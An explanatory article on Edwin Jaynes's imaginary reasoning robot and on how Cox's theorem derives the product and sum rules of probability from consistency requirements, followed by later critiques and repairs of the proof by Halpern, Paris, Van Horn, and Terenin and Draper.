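# Jaynes's reasoning robot and the derivation of probability from consistency

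## Why Jaynes invented a robot, 1946 to 2003

Jaynes's robot is an imaginary reasoning machine that the American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998) used to explain where the rules of probability come from. It appears in the first chapter of his textbook, *Probability Theory* (2003). The robot assigns a degree of plausibility to each statement, and its designers choose the rules for changing it. Building on work by the physicist R. T. Cox, Jaynes argued that only the ordinary rules of probability meet a few modest requirements for such a machine. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later took the robot as a picture of an ideal mind.

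### The policeman and the weak syllogisms

Jaynes begins with a policeman on a dark, apparently deserted street. The policeman hears a burglar alarm and sees a jewellery shop with a broken window. A masked man crawls out through the window with a bag full of jewellery, and the policeman decides at once that he is a thief. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the man could own the shop. He might have been walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and gone in to protect his stock. This story is consistent with everything the policeman saw, though hardly anyone would believe it.

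Deductive reasoning needs a firmer link than the policeman has. Given the premise "if A is true, then B is true", it allows us to infer B from A, and to infer that A is false from the falsity of B. Jaynes calls these the strong syllogisms, a syllogism being an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. Everyday thinking takes the same premise and goes further:

- B is true; therefore A becomes more plausible.
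- A is false; therefore B becomes less plausible.

A weak syllogism makes a conclusion more plausible without proving it. Let A be "it will start to rain by 10 am" and B be "the sky will cloud over before 10 am". Dark clouds at 9:45 do not prove that rain is coming, but a sensible person who sees them changes their plans. A implies B logically, not causally, since rain at 10 cannot cause clouds 15 minutes earlier.

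The policeman's own argument is weaker still, because even its premise is only about plausibility. If the man is a thief, the scene at the window becomes more plausible; the policeman sees that scene; therefore it becomes more plausible that the man is a thief. The argument looks weak in this form, yet it is almost as convincing as a proof. This is partly because of prior information, which is what the policeman knew before he turned the corner. If policemen met masked men in this situation several times a night and the men always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore such scenes. So the form of the argument does not determine whether the plausibility should rise nearly to certainty or barely change. Jaynes took the weak syllogisms from the mathematician George Pólya, who had stated them without numbers, and wanted to add the numbers.

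Some notation makes the problem exact. Capital letters stand for propositions, which are statements with a definite meaning that are either true or false. AB means that A and B are both true. A + B means that at least one of them is true; the plus sign does not mean addition. Not-A, which Jaynes writes as an A with a line over it, means that A is false. "And" and "not" are enough to build every other combination (A + B is the same as denying that A and B are both false), so a robot with rules for those two needs no others. An upright bar means "given", so A|C is the plausibility of A for a reasoner who has information C. If A is "this man is a thief", B is what the policeman saw and C is his experience of the job, then his thinking has moved from A|C to A|BC. The problem is to work out how far apart those two numbers should be.

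The frequency view of probability, which Jaynes argued against from the late 1950s onwards, defines a probability as the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. On that view the question is badly posed, because this masked man leaves this shop only once. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, held instead that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases.

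### From Cox's paper to Bretthorst's edition

In the preface to the 1995 pre-publication text of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes names the works that changed his mind: first a 1939 book by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, then Cox in 1946, Claude Shannon's theory of communication in 1948 and Pólya in 1954. In "Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation", Cox argued that numerical degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability to be consistent. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, Pólya showed in great detail how mathematicians guess before they prove, but he thought that these habits resembled probability theory only qualitatively. Jaynes decided that the resemblance was more than qualitative, and that Cox's theorem, with Pólya's conditions added, proved this.

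Jaynes lectured on Pólya's work at Stanford in 1956 and set out the argument in a paper, *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* According to Larry Bretthorst's *Bibliography* of Jaynes's work, the journal *IRE Transactions on Information Theory* rejected a longer version, Stanford's Microwave Laboratory issued the paper as a report in 1957, and it reached print only in 1988. In the notes, Jaynes calls Cox's paper very important but little known, and describes his own as largely a reaction against the philosophy in William Feller's well-known probability textbook. He also corrects an article he had published earlier in 1957, in which he assumed that the frequency theory was the equal of the older theory of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated probability as common sense in numerical form. He now thought the frequency theory was a special case of Laplace's.

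The Socony-Mobil Oil Company printed five of the lectures, in 1958 according to Jaynes's preface and in 1956 according to a list by his former student Bretthorst. Jaynes kept giving and expanding the lectures at other universities and laboratories until 1970. By the mid-1970s he had a publisher's contract and a nearly finished typescript called *Probability Theory With Applications in Science and Engineering*. He never published it, and Bretthorst did not know why. Jaynes started again on a version that a computer could typeset. In a 1993 reminiscence, *A Backward Look to the Future*, he described himself as "trying desperately to complete a large book" and said he sent fragments of it to interested people.

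Jaynes died on 30 April 1998 with the book unfinished. Most of the later chapters on applications were missing or incomplete. Bretthorst, whom Jaynes had asked to finish the work, decided not to write them because nobody could have told which author had written what. He put in questions for the reader where Jaynes had typed "MUCH MORE COMING". Cambridge University Press published the book in 2003.

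Jaynes introduced the robot at some point during this drafting. It has its own section, "Introducing the Robot", in the "Fragmentary Edition" of *Probability Theory* that he circulated in June 1994. The robot does not appear in the headings of the older texts. The 1970s typescript has lectures on "Plausible Reasoning" and "Laplace's Model Of Common Sense", and the abstract of the Stanford paper starts from the human brain. The robot could still appear in the body of either text, so June 1994 is the latest possible date for its first appearance, and the true date may be much earlier.

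### What the robot is for

The Stanford paper starts from the psychological claim that the human brain does plausible reasoning "in a fairly definite way". A few examples of muddled thinking are enough to dispute this. Jaynes drops the claim in the book, where he writes that real brains are too complicated to explain and that discussion of them is full of "emotion and grotesque misunderstandings". He asks instead how we could build a machine that reasons usefully from incomplete information, on clear principles that express an idealised common sense. The answer is a standard for reasoning, so evidence about how people actually think does not count against it.

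In principle the designers may give the robot any rules they like. Jaynes uses only requirements that he thinks a rational person would want to meet, meaning that they would wish to revise their thinking if they found they had violated one. Readers can then compare the robot's reasoning with their own. Those who find no resemblance are free to reject the robot and design another, but if they come to trust it, Jaynes counts that as an achievement of the theory, not an assumption. The offer is fair but less open than it sounds. One of the requirements is agreement with common sense, so human judgement has already helped shape the robot before readers inspect it.

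Jaynes also had a practical reason for inventing the robot. Common sense may be enough to choose between two hypotheses with very different consequences. But with 10,000 observations and 100 hypotheses that differ only slightly, Jaynes argues, a person is helpless without a computer and a theory of how to program it.

To argue that a machine could reason, Jaynes tells a story about John von Neumann, a founder of computing, whom he heard speak at Princeton in 1948. Someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would specify exactly what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. Jaynes concludes that the only real obstacle to thinking machines is our ignorance of what thinking consists of. Von Neumann's offer covered only tasks that someone had described exactly, so Jaynes needed such a description.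 His requirements are an attempt to provide it for one kind of thinking.

Jaynes calls the robot "quite literally real". By the time he wrote, computers did nearly all difficult probability calculations, and whoever programmed them was designing part of a robot's brain, knowingly or not. He thought most of these robots were bad. Few programs met all his requirements, and most used intuitive methods chosen because they worked in one area.

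### The five desiderata

Jaynes numbers his requirements I, II, IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, and calls them desiderata. He avoids the word "axioms" because an axiom asserts that something is true, while a desideratum only states a goal. He leaves to mathematics the questions of whether any machine can meet all the goals without contradiction and whether they determine a unique set of rules. A critic of a desideratum therefore has to argue that a good reasoner should not want it, or that it is incompatible with the others, because showing that people fall short of a goal does not refute it.

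Desideratum I is that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the robot can always compare two plausibilities. A person breaks this requirement if they call both rain tomorrow and a win for the home team "fairly likely" but will not say whether one is likelier or they are equally likely. Jaynes adds the convention that a larger number means greater plausibility, and he assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny increase in plausibility should produce only a tiny increase in the number. His main reason for using numbers is that the robot has to store its plausibilities physically, for example as a voltage or a binary code. This is a decent argument for using numbers but a poor one for using only one per proposition, since a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. In an appendix, Jaynes also argues that theories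 built only on comparisons are neither simpler nor more general than his own.

Desideratum II is qualitative correspondence with common sense. The robot's plausibilities must change in the same direction as a sensible person's would, though the requirement does not specify by how much. If new information raises the plausibility of A and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then the plausibility of AB must not fall, and that of not-A must fall. For example, someone who hears a gloomy forecast violates the requirement if they become more confident of both rain and a dry day. They also violate it if they become more confident of rain but less confident of "rain, and the bus is late", when the forecast contained nothing new about how buses run in the rain.

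The remaining three define consistent reasoning. Under IIIa, if the robot can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route must give the same result. For example, a juror hears about the fingerprints first and the alibi second, and leans towards guilty. Her reasoning fails this test if hearing the same two facts in the opposite order would have left her leaning towards innocent.

IIIb forbids the robot to ignore relevant evidence that it has. Jaynes describes such a robot as "completely nonideological". People often ignore such evidence, as when a man reads ten reviews of a car but bases his opinion on the three that praise the model he already wanted.

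IIIc requires the robot to assign equal plausibilities wherever its knowledge is the same except for the names of things. Someone might know only that one of two sealed envelopes, marked 1 and 2, contains a cheque. If they think envelope 1 is the better bet, and would switch to the other envelope if the labels were swapped, they are treating the label as evidence.

Jaynes calls I, II and IIIa structural requirements because they govern the inner workings of the robot's brain. He calls IIIb and IIIc "interface" conditions because they concern how the robot's behaviour relates to the outside world. A machine could meet the structural requirements and still be untrustworthy if it discarded half of its evidence and calculated flawlessly from the rest. Jaynes reports that most students are surprised to learn that the list is complete. He holds that it uniquely determines the robot's rules, and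 that these are the product and sum rules of probability, though later critics found gaps in the proof.

### What the robot lacks

The robot holds only one number for each proposition, its plausibility. Jaynes points out that people judge how plausible a statement is and, at the same moment, whether it is welcome, important, amusing or morally right, so a full description of a human state of mind would need many numbers. "The refractive index of water is less than 1.3" prompts very few of these other judgements, while "Your mother-in-law just wrecked your new car" prompts a great many. He suggests that science and mathematics may owe their success to dealing with propositions of the first kind, and he invites others to try "multidimensional" theories of the mind.

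Because the robot has no such reactions, it also has no wishes. Jaynes mostly sees this as an advantage, because computers do not get bored or emotional or pursue hidden motives opposed to ours, which for certain tasks makes them "safer agents than men". But having no wishes also limits what the robot can do on its own. It could tell the policeman how plausible it is that the man is a thief, but whether to arrest him also depends on how bad it would be to seize an innocent shopkeeper or let a burglar go. Jaynes takes up such decisions only in chapter 13.

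The robot must also avoid vague statements at first. Jaynes believed both that Beethoven and Berlioz never met and that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. The robot may consider the first claim because the two men, whose lives overlapped by 24 years, either met or didn't, even though probably nobody can now settle which. The second has no definite meaning that would make it true or false, and Jaynes postpones such propositions to a much later chapter. The robot will also miss insinuations and tactful omissions. Jaynes compares it to a small child who takes every statement literally and blurts out the truth without considering whom it may offend.

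## How the requirements produce the rules of probability

Chapter 2 of *Probability Theory* turns the requirements into equations. Jaynes needs only two rules, one for "and" and one for "not". At the start, the number representing certainty could be 1, 100 or anything else, and the robot might combine plausibilities by adding, multiplying or some other method.

### The rule for "and"

Suppose the robot needs the plausibility of AB on information C. It can first judge how plausible B is. Then, taking B as true, it can judge how plausible A is. If B is false, AB is false as well and the second judgement doesn't matter. So the answer should depend on two numbers:

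AB|C = F(B|C, A|BC)

F is an unknown function that takes in two plausibilities and gives back one. The task is to find out what F can be.

Jaynes uses an example about eyes to show that the plausibility of A and B together, AB|C, cannot depend only on their separate plausibilities, A|C and B|C. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that they have black hair, and reasonably plausible that they have both. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but hardly anyone has both. A formula that used only the separate plausibilities could not distinguish these cases. Including A|BC distinguishes them, because a blue left eye is very implausible once you know that the right eye is brown.

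The plausibility of AB given C could depend on four inputs: A|C, B|C, A|BC and B|AC. Jaynes counts eleven ways of using two or more of them, and reports that Myron Tribus found extreme cases in which nine of the eleven violate common sense. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* (Podobnik and Živko, 2005) works through the possibilities in an appendix. For example, suppose the plausibility of AB depended only on A|BC and B|AC, and let A and B be the same proposition. Each is certain given the other, so the inputs are the same whatever the proposition is, and every proposition would be equally plausible. Only two choices remain, the pair in the equation above and its mirror image, A|C with B|AC. These must give the same result because AB and BA mean the same thing.

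Common sense (desideratum II) also limits the shape of F. A tiny change in an input must produce only a tiny change in the result. If either input rises, the result must rise too, unless the other input represents impossibility.

### Three propositions and the associativity equation

The strongest restriction on F appears when the robot combines three propositions. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, discusses the traveller Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To accept this on his word, we have to believe three things:

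- C: he wrote from memory and did not make the story up.
- B: his memory was sound.
- A: he, or whoever told him, really had seen the Ark.

Let D be our background information, and write x for C|D, y for B|CD and z for A|BCD. The robot can combine C with B first and then bring in A. Or it can combine B with A first and then bring in C. Both routes lead to the plausibility of ABC, so by desideratum IIIa they must give the same number:

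F[F(x,y),z] = F[x,F(y,z)]

This is the associativity equation. It means that grouping the three propositions differently must not change the answer.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this requirement. Suppose F averages its two inputs, and x is 0.8, y is 0.4 and z is 0.2. Combining honesty with memory first gives 0.6, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.4. Combining memory with the sighting first gives 0.3, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.55. The plausibility of Sir John's story would then depend on which pair the robot combined first. Multiplying the same values gives 0.064 with either grouping.

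Addition passes the test too, so the equation does not single out multiplication. But it allows only rules that become multiplication after a change of scale:

w(F(x,y)) = w(x)w(y)

Here w is a continuous function that always rises or always falls. It converts the robot's plausibilities into numbers that combine by multiplication. If the robot combines plausibilities by adding them, for example, w can be the exponential function, because e^(x+y) = e^x × e^y.

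Jaynes's proof, taken from Cox, runs roughly as follows. Let G(x,y) be the rate at which F changes with its second input, divided by the rate at which it changes with its first. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and y, and combining the results, shows that the product G(x,y)G(y,z) does not depend on y. This requires G(x,y) to have the form rH(x)/H(y), where r is a constant and H is a function of one variable. Integration then gives w(F(x,y)) = w(x)w(y)^r, where the logarithm of w is the integral of 1/H. Putting this back into the associativity equation raises w(z) to the power r under one grouping and r² under the other. These powers are equal only if r is 0 or 1, and r must be 1 because 0 would make F ignore its second input.

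The proof assumes that F is smooth enough to differentiate. Jaynes thought this assumption harmless and pointed to an eleven-page proof by the mathematician János Aczél that does not need it. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, object that the robot may have only finitely many plausibilities to put into F, in which case F could not be differentiated.

With the original plausibilities back in place, the solution becomes the product rule:

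w(AB|C) = w(A|BC) w(B|C)

On the new scale, the plausibility that A and B are both true is the plausibility of B times the plausibility of A given B.

The product rule also fixes the ends of the scale. Suppose A is certain given C. Then AB is true exactly when B is, so w(AB|C) equals w(B|C), and learning B leaves A certain. The rule reduces to w(B|C) = w(A|C)w(B|C). This must hold however plausible B is, so w(A|C), the value for certainty, must be 1.

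If A is impossible, then so is AB, and the product rule becomes w(A|C) = w(A|C)w(B|C). This holds for every B only if w(A|C) is zero or infinity. If infinity represents impossibility, w falls as plausibility rises, and replacing w with 1/w makes it rise instead. Jaynes therefore adopts 0 for impossibility and 1 for certainty.

### The rule for "not"

The plausibility that A is false must depend on the plausibility that it is true. Call the function that connects them S:

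w(not-A|C) = S[w(A|C)]

S must fall steadily from 1 to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice must return the original number, since negating a proposition twice gives back the same proposition. Many functions meet these conditions, but S must also be consistent with the product rule.

The robot can work out w(AB|C) by starting from A or by starting from B. If it starts from A, it multiplies w(A|C) by w(B|AC). It can get w(B|AC) by applying S to the value for not-B, which the product rule supplies as w(A and not-B|C) divided by w(A|C). Jaynes chooses a case in which B can be false only if A is true. "A and not-B" is then simply not-B, and "B and not-A" is simply not-A. With x now standing for w(A|C) and y for w(B|C), the two routes agree only if

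x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y]

The left side is the value of AB reached from A, and the right side is the value reached from B.

A robot that used the function (1 − x)/(1 + x) would contradict itself, even though the function falls from 1 to 0 and applying it twice gives x back. When x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, the left side of the equation is about 0.329 and the right side is about 0.318.

The functions that work are

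S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

where m is any positive number. Jaynes finds them by examining how S behaves close to certainty, while Cox differentiates the equation repeatedly. It is easier to check the answer than to find it. With this S, both sides of the equation come to (x^m + y^m − 1)^(1/m), which stays the same when x and y change places.

Rearranging the solution shows that w(A|C)^m and w(not-A|C)^m add up to 1. The robot's designers seem to be free to choose m, but the choice makes no difference. Raising both sides of the product rule to the power m leaves it true, so we can define p as w^m and write both rules in terms of p:

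p(AB|C) = p(A|BC) p(B|C)

p(A|C) + p(not-A|C) = 1

The second is the sum rule, which means that when support for A falls, support for not-A rises by the same amount. If m were 2, the squares of the w values for A and not-A would add up to 1, and p would be w squared.

### One way of reasoning, many scales

A robot could store the square of each probability and reason in exactly the same way. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 and the probability that the bus is late, given rain, is 0.5. An ordinary robot multiplies them and gets 0.3 for "rain and a late bus". The other robot stores 0.36 and 0.25, multiplies them and gets 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. Its sum rule looks odd because it stores 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, and only the square roots of these numbers add up to 1. But it ranks every proposition in the same order as the first robot, and the square roots of its answers are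 the first robot's answers.

Powers are the only changes of scale that leave the product rule as a multiplication. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) refers to this freedom when it describes the probability calculus as unique "up to a constant exponent". Other changes of scale are possible if the product rule may take a different form. Podobnik and Živko give the example of storing the logarithm of p, which turns the multiplication into an addition. Van Horn's *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003) allows for all such changes by stating the theorem in terms of isomorphism. Any system that meets the requirements is isomorphic to probability theory, meaning that it has the same structure under a different labelling.

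Jaynes compares the choice of p with the choice of a temperature scale. Many scales put hot and cold things in the same order, and physicists use the Kelvin scale because the laws of thermodynamics are simplest on it. Similarly, p is no more correct than its square, but the rules for p are simpler.

### "Or" and Bayes's theorem

The rule for "or" follows from the other two. "A or B" is false only when both are false, so its probability is 1 minus the probability of "not-A and not-B". Expanding that with the product and sum rules gives

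p(A + B|C) = p(A|C) + p(B|C) − p(AB|C)

The last term removes the overlap, which the first two terms count twice. If rain has probability 0.6, a late bus 0.4 and both 0.3, the probability of at least one is 0.7. When A and B cannot both be true, the overlap is zero and the probabilities add. Jaynes points out that textbooks usually introduce this addition as an axiom with no obvious justification, whereas here it follows from consistency.

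Bayes's theorem comes from writing the product rule for AB in both orders. Since p(A|BC)p(B|C) and p(B|AC)p(A|C) are both equal to p(AB|C), dividing by p(B|C) gives

p(A|BC) = p(A|C) × p(B|AC) / p(B|C)

The probability of A after learning B is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of B given A, divided by the prior probability of B.

The theorem quantifies the weak syllogisms. If rain by 10 am (A) implies clouds before 10 am (B), then p(B|AC) is 1. When the robot learns that there are clouds, the theorem divides the prior probability of rain, p(A|C), by p(B|C). Since p(B|C) is at most 1, the probability of rain either rises or stays the same. The strong syllogisms are the extreme cases, in which the probabilities reach 1 or 0. Jaynes therefore treats deductive logic as the limit that the robot's reasoning approaches as the robot becomes certain.

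### Where the first numbers come from

So far the rules only calculate some probabilities from others. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) makes this point about both Cox's axioms and the standard ones of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The robot still needs probabilities to start from, and Jaynes turns to desideratum IIIc for these. It requires the robot to assign equal plausibilities to equivalent states of knowledge.

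Suppose exactly one proposition in a list, A1 to An, is true. If the first two labels are exchanged, the old A1 becomes the new A2. Relabelling does not change what a proposition means, so the old A1 and the new A2 must have the same probability, whatever the robot knows.

Next suppose the robot's information gives it no reason to favour either of the two. It then knows the same things about the new list, labels included, as about the old one. IIIc therefore requires the old A1 and the new A1 to have the same probability. The new A1 is the old A2, so the first two propositions on the original list are equally probable. If the robot's information doesn't distinguish between any of the n propositions, the same argument applies to every pair. The n probabilities add up to 1, so each must be 1/n.

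Jaynes follows John Maynard Keynes in calling this the principle of indifference, and he expects readers to be either greatly impressed or greatly disappointed by it. Most people would have guessed 1/n at once, but the argument adds a reason for it. A robot that chose any other values would give different answers to two problems about which it had the same information. Critics dispute whether consistency requires equal probabilities.

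The argument also explains why the robot's internal scale doesn't matter, since it fixes the value of p whatever the robot stores in its memory. Jaynes starts to call p a probability only at this point, because he had not shown until then that the information in a problem determines p.

Jaynes's first example is an urn that holds ten balls of the same size and weight, numbered 1 to 10. Numbers 4, 6 and 7 are black and the rest are white. Someone shakes the urn and draws one ball blindfolded. The robot has no reason to expect one number more than another, so each has probability 1/10. Only one ball is drawn, so the robot can add the probabilities of the three black ones to get a 3/10 probability of drawing black. If M balls out of N are black, that probability is M/N. James Bernoulli used this fraction as the definition of probability in 1713. Laplace began from it a century later, while Jaynes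 remarks that he needed two chapters to reach it.

Few real problems are this symmetrical. Jaynes says the general task of turning information into starting probabilities is open-ended, because the information can be arbitrarily complicated.

### The policeman's calculation

The policeman had to work out how much the scene at the jewellery shop should change his belief that the man was a thief. Jaynes answers this with Bayes's theorem but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Before seeing the window, the policeman gives a probability of 0.001 that the man is a thief. A thief would behave this way with probability 0.1, and an innocent man with probability 0.000001.

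Applying the theorem requires the overall probability of the behaviour, which is the sum of two parts. The probability that the man is a thief and behaves this way is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The probability that he is innocent and behaves this way is 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001. The total is about 0.000101. The first part is about 99% of this total, so the probability that the man is a thief rises to about 0.99.

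Now suppose masked men often climb out of shop windows for innocent reasons, so that an innocent man does this with probability 0.01. The innocent part grows to about 0.01, and the probability of guilt is only about 0.01. The scene still makes guilt ten times as probable as before, as the weak syllogism requires, but the policeman would be wrong to arrest the man on that evidence alone.

A thief is equally likely to behave this way in both versions, but innocent people do so more often in one than in the other. Jaynes's general point is that evidence can raise a probability by a large factor only if that evidence was very improbable beforehand. The 0.001 and the other starting figures did not come from the rules, and a policeman who began with different figures would reach a different answer.

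### What Jaynes says he has proved

Jaynes limits his claim to finite sets of propositions. He allows infinite sets only as the limits of finite ones, because the answer can depend on how the limit is taken. Within that scope, he concludes that any rules that represent plausibility by real numbers, and that differ from probability theory in content and not just in scale, must lead to an inconsistency or violate another of the desiderata.

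Jaynes does not claim to have proved that the rules of probability are consistent. The derivation rules out particular conflicts, such as the one between two ways of grouping ABC, but it does not prove that two valid applications of the rules will never give different answers, such as 1/3 and 2/3. Jaynes cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which he states as the claim that no mathematical system can prove its own consistency. Strictly, the theorem applies to consistent systems with explicit axioms that are strong enough to include a certain amount of arithmetic. He thought that principles from outside probability theory might provide a proof, but left the question open.

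For finite sets, there is little reason to doubt that the product rule and the sum rule are consistent with each other. The proportions of differently marked balls in an urn obey both, so a contradiction between the rules would also be a contradiction in the arithmetic of fractions.

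## What critics found missing in the proof, and the repairs

The proof of the product rule solves the associativity equation for every x, y and z in a continuous range. But desideratum IIIa requires two routes to a conclusion to agree only where the robot can take both, so it supports the equation only when actual propositions have the plausibilities x, y and z. A robot that reasons about one roll of two fair dice has 36 equally likely outcomes, so all its probabilities are fractions with denominators of 36 or less. None lies between 0 and 1/36, and consistency does not constrain F in such gaps.

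Jaynes touches on the question while deriving the rule for "not". He introduces an arbitrary new proposition D and remarks that "by various choices of D" its plausibility can take every value from 0 to 1. This needs infinitely many propositions, yet he limits his theorems to finite sets. These statements are consistent only if D can come from outside the problem.

### The density assumption

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in 1999, credits the mathematician Jeff Paris with noticing the gap. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), Paris gave a complete proof that included an extra condition, the density assumption. It requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, however small, there are four propositions, each implying the one before it, such that the plausibility of each of the last three given its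 predecessor is within that margin of the corresponding number.

This closes the gap because F is continuous, so if the associativity equation holds at points arbitrarily close to every point in the range, it holds everywhere. But no finite set of propositions can meet the condition, and Paris himself did not find it very appealing.

### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Halpern showed that the theorem is false without the density condition, so a better proof could not remove the need for it. He constructed a reasoner that meets the other conditions but cannot be turned into a probabilistic one.

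The reasoner considers twelve possibilities, in four groups of three, and gives each a weight. As in ordinary probability, its belief in V given U is normally the weight of the part of U that lies in V, divided by the weight of U. But whenever U contains the whole fourth group, Halpern has the reasoner shift a tiny share of weight, δ, from that group's first member to its second. The table leaves out the powers of ten by which Halpern multiplies each group's weights, because they cancel.

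| Group | Weights | Belief in the first, given the first two | Belief in the first two, given all three | Belief in the first, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F must combine the values in the third and fourth columns to give the value in the last. We can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Combining 3/5 and 5/11 first gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (group 3). Combining 5/11 and 11/19 first gives 5/19 (group 2), but combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4), so the associativity equation fails.

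The reasoner never encounters this conflict, because no chain of its propositions has those three plausibilities in succession. Its belief in not-A is always 1 minus its belief in A. Halpern proved that a single infinitely differentiable F fits all its beliefs and rises with each input unless the other is 0. Stronger smoothness assumptions therefore cannot repair the theorem.

Changing the scale doesn't turn the beliefs into probabilities either. Suppose a function g did, so that in each row, g of the last value was the product of g of the two values before it. Then g(3/19) would equal g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19) by groups 3 and 1, and g((3 − δ)/19) would equal the same product by groups 4 and 2. So g would give 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 the same value, which is impossible because a change of scale has to keep different values different.

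The reasoner still behaves strangely. Given the fourth group, its beliefs in the first two members are in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ. When it learns that the third member is false, the ratio becomes 3 to 2, although that has no bearing on which of the first two is true. Halpern made δ too small to reverse any ranking given by the undistorted weights, and he conjectured that every reasoner of this kind is close to a probabilistic one. He disputed the claim that Cox's requirements leave no alternative to probability, but he did not suggest abandoning it.

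### Snow's reply

Paul Snow answered an earlier conference version of Halpern's paper in 1998. He pointed out that Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes that the associativity equation holds for all x, y and z, so Cox had not overlooked the problem. Halpern conceded the point in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* and called his own statement about Cox a "glaring inaccuracy".

But Halpern thought the correction made the theorem less persuasive. If F is associative everywhere and smooth enough, calculus alone shows that it is multiplication on some scale, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Cox also has to assume that the equations for "not" hold at all values. With both assumptions, the theorem covers finite domains, but the only reason Halpern could find to impose the equations on plausibilities that never occur was that they hold for some that do.

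### Can we always add more propositions?

A better defence is that no problem is ever closed, because Jaynes reserves the right to bring new propositions into any discussion. Suppose we show Halpern's reasoner three independent spinners, and it assigns plausibilities of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 to their landing on red. For the new proposition that all three land on red, its rule F gives 3/19 if it groups the spinners one way and slightly less if it groups them the other way, so it must contradict itself or change the rule.

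Halpern turned this defence into two theorems. The first assumes that we can extend the finite domain to an infinite one that meets the density assumption, for instance by adding tosses of a fair coin. The second allows every domain to be finite, but requires that there be infinitely many of them, that the same F and S apply to them all, and that the plausibilities be dense across the whole family. He considered the second theorem consistent with the outlook of both Cox and Jaynes.

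The defence works well for a robot, since its designers want one program for every problem. It is weaker against someone with a single finite problem and a rule that causes no trouble there, who can refuse to discuss spinners. Jaynes himself makes fun of irrelevant additions when he criticises Venn diagrams. He writes that we could split "the roof will leak" into cases according to the number of penguins in Antarctica, but that this would be idle. His proof still requires the robot to be able to reason about such additions, whether or not they are useful.

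Embedding does not remove another limitation. Every version of the theorem that Halpern knew of excluded a reasoner with only finitely many degrees of belief. Jaynes suggests a binary code as one way for the robot to store its plausibilities, and a code of fixed length can represent only finitely many values. The density assumption therefore idealises the robot's memory as well as its supply of propositions.

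### Repairs that do without density

Van Horn's 2003 guide to the theorem keeps density as an explicit assumption. It also assumes that plausibilities are real numbers, that logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, that the plausibility of not-A is a nonincreasing function of the plausibility of A, and that F is continuous and increasing. It derives the usual result from these assumptions without differentiating F.

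Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, object that neither this version nor Paris's covers a roll of two dice. They replace density with an axiom called consistency under extension, which requires that rules that work for an event also work for independent repetitions of it. The available chains of propositions within a single roll limit which values the robot can combine. Repetitions let it combine any three plausibilities it holds, because the result of one repetition doesn't affect the next.

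The repetitions also fill the gaps between plausibility values. If a success is neither certain nor impossible, the plausibility of an unbroken run of successes falls towards impossibility as the run gets longer, while the plausibility of at least one failure rises towards certainty. Combinations of such values cover the whole range. With a further axiom about continuity, Terenin and Draper also obtain countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up. The assumption of repetitions is easier to accept than density, but it fits awkwardly with Jaynes's aim. He wanted probabilities for single cases, such as one masked man at one window, and the robot must now imagine the case happening again and again.

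Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops most of Cox's structure, including real numbers, F, S and density. He asks that a logic of plausibility keep four features of ordinary logic:

- Replacing statements with logically equivalent ones changes nothing.
- Defining a new symbol does not affect the plausibility of statements that don't use it.
- Adding irrelevant information to the premise has no effect.
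- If A implies B given the premise, but B does not imply A, then A is less plausible than B.

These requirements determine the numbers as well as the rules. The probability of A given X is the number of ways of assigning "true" and "false" that satisfy both, divided by the number that satisfy X. If X is "A or B", for example, three assignments satisfy it and A is true in two of them, so A has probability 2/3.

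This is the strongest of the repairs for finite problems, but it assumes that everything the reasoner knows can go into the premise as definite statements. Van Horn leaves open whether that is always possible. The assumption matters because the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explicitly rejected the same formula. If the premise contains nothing connecting one raven with another, the formula gives the hundredth raven a probability of 1/2 of being black even after 99 black ones. A reasoner who wants to learn from experience has to put the connection into the premise.

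Van Horn describes a proof by Clayton and Waddington that derives density instead of assuming it, but it needs eleven assumptions. Halpern mentions a conjecture by Nir Friedman that a finite version would follow if the reasoner assigned a different number to essentially every belief. Such a reasoner could not consider the faces of a die equally likely.

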